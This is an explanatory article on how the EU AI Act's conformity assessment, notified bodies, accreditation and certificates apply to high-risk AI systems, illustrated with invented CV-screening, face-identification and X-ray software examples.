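# Conformity assessment, market surveillance and ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 as assurance for high-risk AI

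## What are conformity assessment, certification and market surveillance?

Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. For example, a laboratory might drop a crash helmet onto an anvil, or an auditor might read a supplier's records. Certification is one possible outcome, in which an outside body attests that the product or organisation meets the requirements. Market surveillance comes later, when public authorities check products already on the market and act against those that break the rules.

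Europe has run checks of this kind for decades on toys, lifts and medical devices. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends them to high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest product requirements because of their use or the regulated product they belong to. In July 2026, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed parts of the Act and moved its dates. There are also two voluntary international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work on AI, and companies can obtain a certificate for it. ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on managing AI risks and has no certificate. How much a patient or job applicant can learn from a declaration or certificate about the system that affects them depends on who did the checking, what they checked, and against which requirements.

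Three invented systems will serve as examples. One company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers. Another sells face-identification software that, where national law allows it, searches recorded stadium footage for people on a list of banned visitors. A third makes medical software that reads chest X-rays and marks those that may show a tumour. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's terms as amended. Under those terms, each company is a *provider* because it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The employer, the stadium and the hospital are *deployers* because they use an AI system in their own work.

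### Who assesses, and what they assess

ISO/IEC 17000, an international standard, defines the field's general vocabulary and classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. When the X-ray company's own engineers check their software, they carry out a first-party assessment. The AI Act calls a conformity assessment of this kind, with no outside body, *internal control*. If a hospital tests the software on its own image archive before signing a contract, the assessment is second-party, because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no such interest.

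The provider usually chooses the independent third party and pays its fee. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess.

Assessors can gather evidence through testing, inspection or auditing. Testing determines a characteristic of the object by a set procedure, such as running X-ray software on 5,000 images with known diagnoses and counting the tumours it misses. Inspection is an examination that may rely on professional judgement, as when an engineer looks over a newly installed lift. In an audit, the assessor gathers records, interviews and observations and compares them with the requirements. Certification comes later, when someone reviews the findings, decides whether they are sufficient, and issues a statement.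 Under ISO/IEC 17000, only a third party can certify. When a company makes the same statement about its own product, it is called a *declaration*.

These checks can apply to a product or to an organisation, and the two are easy to confuse. ISO/IEC 42001 is a *management-system standard*, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, not for how a product performs. Suppose the CV-screening company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Auditors from a certification body, a company that audits against a standard and issues certificates, have looked at how the firm runs its AI work, including its policies, division of responsibilities and records of risk assessments. They may have used the CV tool as a sample of that work, but they need not have measured how often it ranks a qualified applicant too low, and the certificate does not give a buyer that figure.

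The legal definitions differ in the same respect. The EU's general definition, which Jacobs and colleagues take from a 2008 regulation, covers requirements for products, processes, services, systems, persons and bodies. The AI Act's definition covers only the requirements that a high-risk AI system itself must meet.

### The New Legislative Framework

That regulation, No 765/2008, deals with accreditation and market surveillance. The EU adopted it with Decision No 768/2008, a template for product laws, and the two form the core of the New Legislative Framework. The AI Act follows that template. The method is easier to see with a simpler product, such as a toy.

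1. The legislature writes *essential requirements* into the law. They describe a result and leave the design open. A toy for children under three, for instance, must not have parts small enough to swallow or inhale.
2. European standards bodies supply the detail. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that they write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The one for toys gives the dimensions of a small cylinder, and a loose part that fits wholly inside it fails. Makers may meet the law in some other way, but following the standard earns them a *presumption of conformity*, a legal head start.
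3. Someone assesses the product. Depending on the product, this may be the maker alone or a *notified body*, an assessor, usually private, that a member state has designated for third-party assessments under EU product law. Decision No 768/2008 offers lawmakers eight standard procedures to choose from, with the letters A to H.
4. The maker signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the claim, and affixes the CE mark.
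5. National authorities police the market. They can demand documents, test samples and order dangerous products off the shelves.

Under the AI Act, the CE mark is a marking by which "a provider indicates" that a system conforms. No authority awards it, though shoppers often take it for an official seal of approval. For many products, nobody outside the company has examined the claim before sale. If a notified body was responsible for assessing a high-risk AI system, that body's identification number follows the mark.

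Only public authorities carry out market surveillance, the fifth step. Two other activities have similar names. In *post-market monitoring*, the provider collects and analyses data on how its own system performs in use, as when the X-ray company asks hospitals about missed tumours. A *surveillance audit* is a periodic visit by an assessor to an organisation it has already certified.

AI is often part of products that EU law already regulates, and the Commission fitted it into this scheme to avoid assessing the same product twice. Jacobs and colleagues trace the choice to a Commission white paper of 2020. Using the common template let the drafters add the AI checks to existing ones. The scheme suits the CV tool less well. It was developed around physical hazards, for which engineers can often agree on a simple test like the toy cylinder. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including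 the right not to suffer discrimination, and there is no equally simple test for whether a ranking of job applicants is unfair.

### Who vouches for the assessor

A hospital that buys the X-ray software relies on the provider's declaration, which rests in part on a notified body's certificate. The certificate is reliable only if the notified body knows how to assess such software and has no stake in passing it, so someone has to assess the notified body too.

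*Accreditation* is a formal finding that an assessor is competent and impartial for a given task. In the EU, this is largely the job of national accreditation bodies. Regulation No 765/2008 provides for a single body in each country. Jacobs and colleagues describe it as a non-profit body that exercises public authority and continues to monitor private assessors after first approving them. All four researchers work at DAkkS, the German accreditation body, so they know the system from the inside but are not neutral about its importance. The chain of oversight ends with the state, which gives the accreditation body its authority.

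Accreditation concerns an assessor's competence, but only a member state can make the assessor a notified body under EU product law. A *notifying authority* in that state assesses the candidate, designates it, and notifies the Commission and the other member states. A certification body that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates needs no such designation, since the certificate is voluntary.

Accreditation bodies judge assessors against international standards, with a different one for each kind of work:

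| Standard | Assessors it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Certifying the CV-screening company to ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Certifying the face-identification software against a product standard |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining a lift on site |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measuring how often the face-identification software picks the wrong person |

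An accreditation covers only its stated scope. A body's long experience of auditing management systems does not show that it can measure the error rate of a face-matching algorithm.

### What makes an AI system high-risk

"High-risk" is a legal category based on what a system is for, so a low failure rate does not take a system out of it. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* start with whether the software is an AI system and what intended purpose its provider has specified. Sales material, instructions for use and technical documentation all count in determining that purpose, so a company cannot easily advertise a tool for hiring and then disclaim that use in the manual.

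An AI system can be classified as high-risk on two grounds. The first is based on existing product law, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two conditions that must both be met. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment under that law. The X-ray software meets both conditions because it is itself a medical device, and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs a diagnosis.

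In July 2026 the European Union changed the scope of these rules. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs third-party assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as interference with radio signals, no longer meets the second condition. These changes do not affect the X-ray software, which qualifies as a product in its own right.

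Annex I also has two sections. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices and toys. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery, the requirements are to be introduced through each sector's own rules.

The second ground is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the first of the three invented systems is on the list. The stadium software is also on the list, as *remote biometric identification*, because it identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their faces with a database. The law treats a phone that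 checks its owner's face before unlocking differently, because it makes a one-to-one comparison.

A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which can be the case when it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it before sale and register the system. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people. A tool that scores applicants on their personal data profiles them, so the CV-screening company could not use the exemption.

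### What the law then demands

Articles 9 to 15 contain the substantive requirements for the system, and Article 17 adds one for the company behind it.

- Under Article 9, the provider runs a continuous risk-management process that identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and brings them down to an acceptable level.
- Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data with which the provider trains, validates and tests the system, including checks for bias.
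- For Article 11, the provider writes technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities and notified bodies what they need to judge it.
- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it runs.
- Article 13 entitles deployers to instructions that let them understand the system's output, abilities and limits.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use.
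- Article 15 calls for appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 17 requires a *quality management system*, the documented policies, procedures and responsibilities by which a provider keeps its systems compliant.

These articles contain no pass mark. The Act does not specify, for example, what share of tumours the X-ray company's software may miss. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the company must test the software before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The remaining risk must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider initially makes that judgement. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A hospital that cuts its radiology staff because it has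 bought the software may create a danger that is largely beyond the provider's control.

Article 17, by contrast, covers how a provider runs its company. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists requirements ranging from design control and data management to incident reporting and an accountability framework for managers and staff. An assessor can check most of them without running the product. The provider may scale these arrangements to its size but must keep the rigour needed for its systems to comply. The July 2026 amendment kept that rule and added explicit references to start-ups, other small and medium-sized firms, and small mid-caps, which are the next size up.

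### When the rules apply

No provider has to meet these requirements yet. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as the CV tool and the face-identification software. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of a product covered by Annex I, such as the X-ray software. The amendment postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, which the 2024 Act had set.

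According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the European Union postponed the original date because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment in the member states. It reasoned that keeping the date would have raised the cost of compliance by more than the date was worth. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management systems, and were still working on the rest, so the law contained requirements that no published standard yet specified in technical detail.

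Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption applies to the type and model, so if a single unit was lawfully on the market in time, later copies are exempt too. A private employer could therefore buy the CV tool in 2029 without anyone having assessed it under the Act, as long as the first copy went on sale before 2 December 2027 and the design had not changed significantly since.

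## Which high-risk AI systems must an outside body assess?

A CV tool that first goes on sale after 2 December 2027 will fall fully under the Act, but its provider can still assess it without an outside body. Under Article 43, who carries out a conformity assessment depends on why the system counts as high-risk and, in some cases, on whether the provider has followed harmonised standards, but not on the system's error rate.

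### Article 43 as a decision procedure

In July 2026 the European Union replaced the paragraph of Article 43 on regulated products, but the European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the original wording. With that change included, a provider can work through four questions in order and stop at the first "yes".

1. Does the high-risk system fall under a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts? The provider follows the procedure in that law, with some additions from the AI Act. This holds even if Annex III also lists the use.
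2. Is the system high-risk because of a product in Section B, such as a car, an aircraft or a machine? Article 43 does not apply, and the sector's own rules determine the procedure.
3. Is it a biometric system under point 1 of Annex III? The provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or *common specifications*, which the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. Any other provider needs a notified body.
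4. Does the use fall under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which run from critical infrastructure to justice and democratic processes? The provider uses internal control.

The CV tool's provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, because recruitment falls under employment in point 4 of Annex III. The provider may pay a consultant for a second opinion, but no notified body has a role, and the provider does not have to follow a harmonised standard first. The same rule applies to software that scores loan applicants or marks exams.

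The third question determines whether the stadium's face-identification software needs an outside assessment. Its provider must use a notified body if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, or if it has not applied those that do exist or has applied a standard only in part. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body needs to assess only the restricted part. Most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026, so a company preparing such software now has to plan for an outside assessment. Once the full set exists, a company that follows it can do without one.

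The provider may choose any notified body, except that a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions. This exception applies only to outside assessment, so a company selling face identification to the police could still choose internal control if it has applied the standards in full.

A further variation, dating from July 2026, applies when one company or corporate group develops both the face-identification system and the general-purpose AI model it runs on. If the system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such systems, is now generally responsible for it. The Commission must give the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays for it.

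A provider that substantially modifies its system must repeat the conformity assessment. Changes that a system makes by learning after sale are exempt if the provider planned them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The CV company could therefore let its tool learn from new hiring decisions every month without a new assessment, as long as the resulting changes were ones it had planned and described.

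### AI inside regulated products

The first question is enough to decide which rules apply to the X-ray software, and its provider follows the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. That law offers more than one procedure for such software. In one, a notified body audits the company's quality management system and assesses its technical documentation. In another, the notified body examines a representative version of the device, and further checks cover production.

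Whichever procedure the company chooses, under the amended Article 43(3) the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements for the system itself and the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The notified body keeps its powers to examine the AI documentation and run tests, and the quality management system remains under surveillance after approval. The company can build the Article 17 material into the quality system it already keeps for medical-device law.

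The list of requirements may still shrink, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit where a Section A law already provides equal or better protection.

The first question comes first because a system can fall under both Annex III and product legislation. Software for ranking emergency patients, for example, is listed in Annex III, and on that ground alone the provider would carry out the assessment itself. But such software is normally also a medical device, and since July 2026 the law has expressly stated that the product procedure prevails.

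For some products, that procedure need not involve a third party. A toymaker may assess its own toy if it follows harmonised standards for all the relevant safety requirements. If the toy contains high-risk AI, the toymaker must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements to keep this option. The European Union added a sentence to reassure manufacturers that including high-risk AI does not by itself oblige them to use a third-party procedure.

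The rule looks circular because a product's AI is high-risk only if the product must undergo third-party assessment, yet the toymaker can avoid that assessment by following standards. Jacobs and colleagues point out that, on a strict reading, the toy's AI would then not be high-risk. They reject that reading because the rule about also applying AI standards would then cover no cases. The European Commission reaches the same conclusion in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). The choice of procedure does not change the classification, so a toymaker who avoids the notified body still has to meet the AI Act's duties. The final wording of Article 43(3) fits this view.

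Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system under rules written for notified bodies, but it also permits a route without a notified body. It does not specify who assesses a toymaker's quality management system on that route.

### What the sectoral procedures leave out

Until July 2026, the AI Act did not add any audit of the organisation to the product procedures. To find out how much that mattered, Jacobs and colleagues mapped every procedure available under the AI Act and the Section A laws. Their table lists the procedures against the product categories in each law. A cross means that the maker may use that procedure for that category, and small numbers show which procedures the maker must combine and which are alternatives. The table shows what the law permits, but not which options makers choose or how many faults assessors find.

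Each of the eight lettered modules in the EU's template was available for at least one product. The AI Act's notified-body procedure closely resembles Module H1, which combines an audit of the company's whole quality system with an examination of the design. Few product laws offer H1, and the researchers name the laws on lifts and cableways as the exceptions.

For some other products, a notified body examines a product type under Module B, and the maker then checks for itself under Module C that production matches that type. This combination is the only option for the middle category of personal protective equipment, and for toys whose maker has not applied harmonised standards. Modules F and G rely on verifying finished products or single units. None of these four modules requires an audit of the organisation.

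A one-time test may be enough for a helmet, since the design stays the same afterwards. An AI system can change as it learns, or fail in ways the test did not reveal. Jacobs and colleagues therefore consider a one-time examination of many AI systems inconclusive unless someone also checks, and keeps checking, how the company handles unexpected behaviour. Their argument is strongest for systems that learn in use. Testing a fixed X-ray model on a set of images can give a meaningful result, but the model's error rate may still rise when a hospital buys a new scanner.

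The researchers were criticizing the Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment, which would have added an audit of the quality management system but removed the rules on examining and testing the AI itself. Under Module H, which rests on quality assurance alone, a notified body could have approved the company without assessing its AI system. The final law includes both checks, so this criticism no longer applies to Section A products that go to a notified body.

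Their objection to the classification itself is still valid. Product laws require third-party assessment based on a product's hazards, and most of their drafters were not thinking about AI. If adding AI makes a formerly low-risk product dangerous, the AI Act has no general way to move it into the high-risk class.

Custom-made medical devices are the researchers' most serious example. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, the maker of such a device generally needs a notified body only if the device is an implant in Class III, the highest risk class. Without mandatory third-party assessment, AI in the device does not count as high-risk under the product rules, so the requirements on data, oversight and accuracy do not apply. The researchers think this was probably unintended and call for an urgent correction, but the amending regulation does not contain one.

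The gap is fairly narrow because a custom-made device is one made for a particular patient on a written prescription. X-ray software that many hospitals buy does not qualify. The gap could matter more if developers begin to build diagnostic or treatment software for individual patients.

### Machinery under its own law

The European Union moved machinery to Section B, so neither Article 43 nor its new audit of the quality management system applies to it. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for the system and its rules on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can gain a presumption of conformity by following the standards written for the AI Act.

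The European Commission's examples of safety components include a camera system that stops a factory robot's arm when a person comes near. The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment for components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if they follow harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues welcome this rule because the use of AI itself triggers the outside check.

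The rule may not cover a camera model whose parameters are fixed before delivery, because the maker could argue that such a model does not evolve. If that argument succeeds, the maker may be able to do its own assessment of the component by following standards, or the component may not need outside assessment at all.

Even a robot that does need a notified body can go through Modules B and C, which involve no audit of the company. The Commission's new task is to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, not to change these modules. A robot maker may therefore have to keep a quality management system for its AI that no outside body audits before sale, a gap that lawmakers closed for the X-ray company.

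### Systems that avoid the high-risk class

The AI Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. Whether AI inside a product is high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a safety component. Lawmakers clarified that definition in July 2026 because the original did not explain "safety function". Article 6(1a) now excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety, an exception set out in Article 6(1b).

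The European Commission had already applied much the same test in its draft guidelines, under which AI can be a safety component even if it has no safety purpose. AI that tunes the flame in a gas heater to save fuel counts as one if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that learns when a household wants the heating on does not count, because a fault would cause only discomfort or a higher bill. The guidelines also treat a system that times a lift's doors as a safety component, but not one that recommends music in a toy.

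Under the new wording, AI that only improves a machine's efficiency, and could at worst ruin the goods inside it, may also fall outside the class. The general definition includes components whose failure would endanger property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety.

Article 6(1c) removes more AI systems from the high-risk category by excluding products that need third-party assessment only because of risks such as radio interference. For example, a Wi-Fi smoke alarm might use AI to tell smoke from steam, which is a safety function, but EU radio-equipment law lets the maker assess the alarm's safety without a third party. If that is the only Annex I law that applies, and a third party is needed only for the radio signal, the AI is not high-risk.

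Annex III systems can leave the class by a different route, Article 6(3). ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists its four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
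- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Meeting one condition is enough, except for systems that profile people, such as the CV-ranking tool.

Suppose the CV company also sells a program that copies dates and degrees from CVs into a table. Turning free text into structured data is a standard example of a narrow procedural task, so the program could be exempt on its own. But the company could not split up its ranking tool to claim the exemption for the parts. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft guidelines to mean that a component stays outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* offers employers a rule of thumb from the same draft: a system is likely to be high-risk if it materially influences a decision about someone's career prospects, livelihood or rights.

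These readings could change. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

In July 2026 the European Union kept the duty to register exempt systems in an EU database but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to include a summary of their grounds for the exemption, so a rejected job applicant can see which condition the provider relied on but not why it thought the condition applied. Authorities can still request the full reasoning and correct a wrong classification.

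### The argument over self-assessment

Lawmakers relied on self-assessment because, according to recital 125 of the Act (reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm), existing certifiers' experience is in product safety and AI outside that field poses different kinds of risk. The recital limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase", so lawmakers presented the arrangement as a starting point.

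Cost and capacity support the same choice. The high-risk rules were postponed partly because national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. If every recruitment, credit and exam-marking tool also needed assessment by a notified body, providers could face long queues and would have to pay for an assessment at the start and after any substantial modification, a burden that would be heaviest for small companies.

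The provider also knows its system better than an outside assessor does. The CV company knows where its training data came from and which fixes it tried, and it can rerun its tests whenever an engineer changes the model. An outside assessor works largely from documents the company wrote.

But the company that knows the most about the system also has the most to gain from a favourable result. The provider of the CV software chooses the metrics, sets the thresholds, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and then declares that it has complied. Rejected applicants cannot easily check any of this because they see only the rejection, whereas a hospital can test the X-ray software on its own archive before buying it.

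The treatment of standards makes the position harder to defend. A face-identification company or toymaker can avoid an outside assessor only by following standards that others helped to write, whereas the CV company may assess itself without following any. A shortage of experienced certifiers cannot fully explain the difference, because it would affect biometric systems too. Lawmakers may have considered misidentifying someone more serious than misranking them, but misranking might be just as serious for a person whom the same tool rejects for dozens of jobs.

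Outside assessment also has weaknesses. Notified bodies usually depend on fees from the companies they assess, and without agreed standards they too would have to decide what counts as fair. Jacobs and colleagues object more specifically that internal control assesses the quality management system only once, without the continuing surveillance that the notified-body procedure includes. A periodic outside audit would address that weakness even if the provider still tested its own product.

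The Commission could introduce such an audit without a new act of Parliament. Under Article 43(6), it can extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the uses in points 2 to 8. It must consider how well internal control protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies. No provider has yet had to carry out internal control under the Act, so there is no record of how well it works. If the Commission extends the procedure, recruitment and credit would be sensible places to begin, because people refused a job or credit have little means of telling whether the system made a mistake.

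## What does an assessment consist of, and who checks the assessors?

Whether a provider assesses its own system or brings in a notified body, the assessment starts with a technical file, in which the provider describes the system, how it built the system and how well the system works. The CV company checks its own file, but the face-identification company needs a notified body until the standards for its product are finished, so its stadium software is the main example here.

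### The technical file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine parts that the file must contain, so far as they apply. The face-identification company might fill them in as follows:

| Part | Contents for the stadium software |
|---|---|
| General description | Its purpose (finding banned visitors in recorded footage), version, hardware and user interface, with instructions for stadium staff |
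| Development | Design choices and the reasons for them, any face-matching model from another company, the origin and labelling of the training photographs, signed test reports, cybersecurity measures, and changes planned in advance |
| Operation and control | Expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people, foreseeable errors and harms, and the means by which staff can oversee the system |
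| Performance metrics | Why the chosen measures of accuracy suit this task |
| Risk management | The process that Article 9 requires |
| Changes | What the company has altered over the system's life |
| Standards | The harmonised standards it applied, or a detailed account of how it met the requirements without them |
| Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity |
| Monitoring after sale | The plan for evaluating how the system performs in use |

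Accuracy figures for particular groups can show a problem that is not visible in the average. Suppose 40,000 people attend a match and the software wrongly flags four of them, or one in 10,000. If two of the four belong to a group that makes up a tenth of the crowd, the error rate for that group is one in 2,000, nine times the rate for everyone else. The company must report accuracy for such groups, but Annex IV sets no limit on the difference between groups.

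Annex IV also requires a description of the training data, but not the data itself. An assessor who reads only the file might learn that the company used two million labelled photographs, but not whether the labels are correct.

Smaller firms may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The X-ray company writes one file covering both the AI Act and medical-device law.

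### Internal control

Annex VI, as reproduced in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, consists of three checks. The CV company carries them out as follows:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical file to judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that its design and development process, and its monitoring after sale, match what the file describes.

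For the last check, if the file states that two people labelled every CV in the training data, the company has to confirm that they did. It then signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

Annex VI does not require the checker to be independent of the people who built the tool. It also does not require a separate report or set an expiry date. One company might ask a compliance team to rerun every bias test, while another might have its lead engineer read through the file in an afternoon. Both would sign the same kind of declaration, and a buyer could not tell from it which company had been more careful. The provider is still responsible if an authority later finds that the tool breaks the rules.

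### The notified-body procedure

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes a procedure that combines an audit of the company with an examination of its product. The face-identification company applies separately for each. The audit application must list every AI system the company develops under the same quality management system, with a technical file for each. In both applications, the company declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and keep the most favourable answer.

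In the audit, the notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision. Annex VII does not prescribe an audit method. An auditor might trace one fault from a software trial through the company's records to see who reported it, who investigated it, and whether anyone updated the risk assessment as a result.

The notified body then examines the technical file for the stadium software. If its task requires it, the body must be given full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. It can then look for problems that the file may not reveal. For example, if the same people appear in both the training and test photographs, the software may look more accurate than it will be with strangers.

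If doubts remain, the notified body can ask the company for more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". An assessment can therefore end without any testing by the notified body, and a stadium may buy certified software whose error rate nobody outside the company has measured.

The notified body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), only after exhausting all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and then making a reasoned request. Intellectual-property and trade-secret law still applies. The limit on access may matter little for face identification, because an assessor can learn a good deal by running the software on photographs it chooses. Annex VII does not specify who decides whether the other means are exhausted,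 but a company that refuses access risks not getting a certificate.

If the software meets the requirements, the notified body issues a *Union technical documentation assessment certificate*, which identifies the provider and the system and states the conclusions of the examination and any conditions. Otherwise, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the refusal must explain what was wrong with them, and the company must retrain the system before applying again. This retraining rule also applies to the X-ray software.

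A company that passes the assessment must still sign its own declaration of conformity. Jacobs and colleagues warn that the CE mark does not protect a provider against product liability, so someone harmed by a defective system may still have a claim.

Annex VII leaves much to the assessor's judgement, so two notified bodies might examine the same software quite differently. VDE, a German engineering and testing organisation, describes a draft standard, prEN 18285, that should make assessments more consistent. It sets out phases and checkpoints for an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each requirement of the Act.

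After approval, the notified body carries out periodic surveillance audits. The company must let it into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems, and the notified body may test certified systems again. Annex VII sets no minimum frequency for these audits, but the Medical Devices Regulation does. If the X-ray company chooses the route based on its quality management system, Annex IX of that law requires an audit at least once every 12 months and an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

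### The life of a certificate

The stadium software's certificate can last up to four years. The European Commission's *Article 44* page gives this limit for systems listed in Annex III and five years for systems covered by Annex I. The notified body can renew a certificate for further periods of the same maximum length, but only after a reassessment.

The notified body must also suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. Which of these it does depends on how serious the problem is. It must give reasons, and the company can appeal.

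Few software companies leave a product unchanged for four years, so the rules on changes may matter more than the expiry date. Article 3(23) of the Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The duty to repeat the assessment after such a change applies even if only the current customer will use the modified version. Three examples show how the rules might work for the stadium software:

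- The original file explains that the software will learn from staff corrections and adjust its matching threshold within a stated range. The company tested it at both ends of that range. An adjustment within the range needs no new assessment.
- The company adapts the software to a new type of camera, which could affect its accuracy. It must inform the notified body, which decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.
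- The company begins to sell the software for identifying people live at the gates. This changes the intended purpose, so the company needs a new assessment.

Article 43(4) mentions planned changes only for systems that continue to learn after sale. A company that sells a fixed model but plans to release a retrained version every year could still rely on the general definition, which covers only unplanned changes. It is less clear how specific the plan must be. A promise to "improve accuracy" would cover almost any update, but Annex IV requires a detailed description of the changes and of how the system will remain compliant.

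Under internal control, no outside body reviews these decisions in advance. The CV company decides whether its own update is a substantial modification, and it can avoid a new assessment by deciding that it is not.

A stadium that substantially modifies the software becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on all of a provider's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now specifies what help the original company must give. Where relevant, this includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

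### How an assessor becomes a notified body

A testing company that wants to assess the stadium software applies to a notifying authority in its own country. It must specify which types of AI it is competent to assess, using codes that the July 2026 law added to the Act. It would probably need both AIB 0201, which covers remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, which covers machine-learning systems that process images and video. For the X-ray software, it would need AIP 0111, the code for medical devices, instead of AIB 0201.

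The list has no code for recruitment software because the Act gives notified bodies no role in assessing it. If the Commission extended outside assessment to CV tools, it would probably have to add a code, and assessors would then need designations covering that code.

The European Commission's *Article 31* page sets out what the authority must check. A notified body must be independent of the provider it assesses, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its top managers or assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. However, the body may use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations. The body, its top managers and its assessors also may not do consultancy work that could compromise their independence. For example, the testing company could not assess the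 face-identification company's system after advising the company on how to pass.

A notified body also needs liability insurance and permanent staff who understand the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements. It may hire a laboratory to run face-matching tests, but its own staff must be able to judge the laboratory's work.

An applicant can use accreditation to show that it meets these conditions, though the Act does not require it. Under Article 30, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. If any of them objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the designation is justified, according to the text on Springlex.

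Jacobs and colleagues report that European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the product-certification standard, for the Annex VII procedure. The association chose it because Annex VII involves examining the technical file as well as auditing the company. The preference is not binding, but a certification body accredited only to audit management systems, such as those under ISO/IEC 42001, would have to show separately that it can assess the AI itself.

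The European Commission's *Article 28* page lists conditions that the notifying authority itself must meet. The officials who decide on a designation must not be the people who assessed the applicant. The authority may not sell consultancy or compete with the bodies it supervises, and its staff need expertise in fields such as AI and law, including fundamental rights. A member state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body.

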